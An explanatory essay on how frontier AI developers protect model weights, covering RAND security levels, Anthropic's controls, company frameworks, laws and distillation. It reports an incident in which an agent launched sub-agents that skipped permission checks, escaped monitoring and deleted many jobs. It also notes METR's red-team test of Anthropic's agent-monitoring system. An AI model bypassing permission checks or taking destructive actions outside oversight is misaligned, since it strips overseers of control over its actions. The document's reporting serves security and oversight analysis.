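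Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop those attackers. This narrows the dispute over the December ratings. RAND and Anthropic may disagree about whether the company fully meets SL3, but neither puts it at SL4. Anthropic's claim about its competitors is less certain, because the company presumably can't inspect their internal systems, just as RAND couldn't inspect Anthropic's.

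The report lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing data
- two-party approval for access to weights
- machines that run only approved programs
- physical security keys for logging in
- checks that each device is authorised
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be located
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- a network divided into segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
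- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved network locations

Several of these match RAND's examples for SL3. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't show which. So readers can't tell, for example, whether the two-party rule covers every administrator or how low the limits on outgoing data are.

At least four of the controls (two-party approval, security keys, device checks and hourly logins) probably rely on the systems that manage Anthropic's accounts and devices. If one administrator acting alone could change those systems, the four controls would offer much less protection than four independent ones. The list doesn't include confidential computing, but it may be incomplete, so Anthropic may still use it.

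Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as the company makes its models harder to misuse through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The second reason also makes the ratings less reliable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI has improved every stage of hacking. If a criminal gang can now do what once took a team of specialists, a company that was at SL3 in 2024 may no longer be able to stop the attackers SL3 was meant for.

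### What a thief could take from Anthropic

According to the August report, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts because of its hacking abilities. Fable's extra safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos.

Anthropic also has a stronger model, Model 2, which it uses heavily for coding and other internal work and has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for giving it only the existing level of protection.

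The report also describes failures inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, so the company found out from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The published accounts don't mention weights, but an agent that copied files without deleting anything might have gone unnoticed.

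Another incident resembles the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and may be the same one, although the details differ. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and they could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and closed it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The quick response is reassuring, but two weeks would have been long enough to copy a weight file over a fairly slow connection.

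### Guarding people and offices

Some of the recent spending on security goes on people and buildings. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times report, from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tents. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's most advanced AI team works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

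In a filing for investors before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. A company can face legal action for misleading investors, so the filing is somewhat better evidence of the threat than a blog post, but it doesn't show how well the company's screening works.

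### What the companies promise

Anthropic has loosened its security commitments in one important respect. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this commitment lasted through the version 2 series. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer contains it as a general rule.

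The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, instead combines regular risk reports and a plan for future safeguards with recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that the theft of weights should not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic does not yet meet this standard itself, because its security is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

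The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs security controls, including limits on access and protection against compromised suppliers. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities.

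Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its version of September 2025, refers directly to RAND's scale. It recommends security of roughly the following levels:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Speed up AI research substantially | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 |

Google DeepMind offers these levels as recommendations for the whole field, on the grounds that one company's security does much less good if others with similar models don't match it. By this scale, a company at SL3 would be underprotected once its models could automate research. It may not be obvious when that happens. Anthropic's best tests of the relevant skills have become too easy for its models, so the tests no longer show how close the models are to automating research.

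### How outsiders can check

AI companies have a good reason not to publish every detail of their security, since that would help attackers, but the secrecy also hides any security promises they have broken. The practical compromise is to have an independent reviewer see everything and publish only a conclusion.

Anthropic's policy provides for external reviews. According to thezvi, the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested one for the August report but didn't. OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits with public summaries. Such a summary is useful only if it names the attackers the auditor considered. Many standard security certificates show that a company follows orderly procedures, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

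A member of METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. RAND could hardly have found these weaknesses without inside access. A similar test of the barriers around the weights, with a published verdict for each of RAND's attacker classes, would resolve most of the disagreement about the December ratings.

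### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US state law on frontier AI. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer that openly chose SL2 could comply.

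Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer would not have to report the theft if a foreign agency copied a model and used it quietly for research. This is another reason why the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is not very reassuring.

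The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a legislative proposal from June, suggests a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone had been hurt. That seems the better rule, because a stolen model can do harm years later, by which time it will be too late for other developers to learn from the theft.

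New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, is the first in any US state to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, the same year the SL5 task force hopes developers will be able to reach its standard.

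The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, explains how a developer can show that it complies. Each developer must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. For unreleased weights, the code calls for measures such as encryption and a register of every place copies are stored. The developer must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

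The European code is therefore more specific about weights than California's law, and it treats a theft of weights as serious even if nobody is injured. But it largely lets developers decide how far to protect themselves against states. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the code, that developers are free to copy.

These laws build on policies that the companies had already written for themselves. The policies are now more binding, since a developer in California can be fined for ignoring its own framework. But a developer can also reduce some of its legal duties by weakening the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Independent audits don't remove this problem if the auditor checks only whether the company does what it promised.

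### How much security to buy

A company can't easily match the resources of the strongest attackers RAND describes, and it knows less than its own government about what foreign agencies are doing. The case for a national effort towards SL5 starts from these disadvantages. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with developers.

Anne Neuberger, who ran intelligence operations at the NSA before she became a White House adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. She says they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The two positions are compatible, because a government can help with the parts that only it can provide and still require companies to pay for the rest.

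Stronger security takes money and staff time. If the 150 product engineers in Anthropic's 2026 hardening programme each spent three months away from their usual work, their time alone came to about 37 person-years. The loss of research time may matter more. Rosen's list of improvements includes isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow the development of new models.

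A simple calculation shows when the delay is worth it. Suppose that a developer is six months ahead of a rival, that a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and that stricter security slows research by 10%. (These figures are invented.) Over a year, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress. If it cares only about its lead, the security pays for itself when

cut in the yearly chance of theft × 6 months > 1.2 months,

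so it has to lower the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A company that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year would not buy this security. One that expects a determined state to succeed sooner or later probably would.

The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to others, such as attacks on hospitals or help with weapons. The developer bears only a small part of that harm, so it will tend to buy too little security even if it judges its own interests perfectly. This is the strongest argument for a legal requirement or a subsidy. A requirement also prevents a careful developer from falling behind careless ones in the same country, though it would not slow foreign competitors.

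A national programme could also create a new single point of failure, for example if several developers moved their best models into one government-approved facility. Separate facilities that meet the same standard would cost more but avoid some of that risk.

There is also an argument that theft gets too much attention. In thezvi's view, good security against theft "barely gets you into the stadium", because it doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its own model or using it to gain too much power. That is a reason not to treat SL5 as a complete safety plan, but it doesn't make theft less harmful, and thezvi still wants stronger protection for Model 2.

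### Copying a model through its answers

A more direct objection is that rivals can gain a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. If this works well, expensive protection for the weights may achieve very little. In its September threat report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

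Anthropic makes its product slightly worse to hinder distillation. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users see only a summary because the full reasoning is especially useful for training another model. With Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites many of the main model's comments between the steps of a task.

Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the answers that users would see. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round it.

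Distillation makes theft less valuable. If the rival in the earlier calculation could close three of the six months by copying answers, a theft would reduce the developer's lead by only the other three. Security would then have to prevent twice as many thefts to be worth the same delay.

| Slowdown in research | Progress lost in a year | Required cut in the chance of theft, without distillation | With distillation |
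|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 4 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 40 points |
| 30% | 3.6 months | 60 points | Not worth it at any level |

On these assumptions, distillation weakens the case for the most disruptive security measures but barely affects the case for those that take up little research time, such as blocking unnecessary outgoing traffic.

The main reply is that training on a model's answers produces a different model. A rival needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and the new model learns only from answers to the questions the rival asked. It may imitate the original well on common tasks but fail on difficult ones. Someone who steals the weights immediately gets all of the original's abilities, including any that nobody has discovered yet.

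Stealing the weights would make distillation much easier. Someone who holds them can generate as many answers as their chips allow, including the full reasoning, without risking a closed account. They could use those answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Anthropic warned in its August report that better defences against distillation also increase the incentive to steal, so a developer that improves only those defences may push a determined rival towards theft.

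Distillation also requires access to the model. Outsiders can't collect answers from a model like Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for its own staff, unless they first get into the company or recruit an employee. The objection is therefore weakest for the models that matter most to a developer's lead, which are the ones the SL5 standard is mainly meant to protect.
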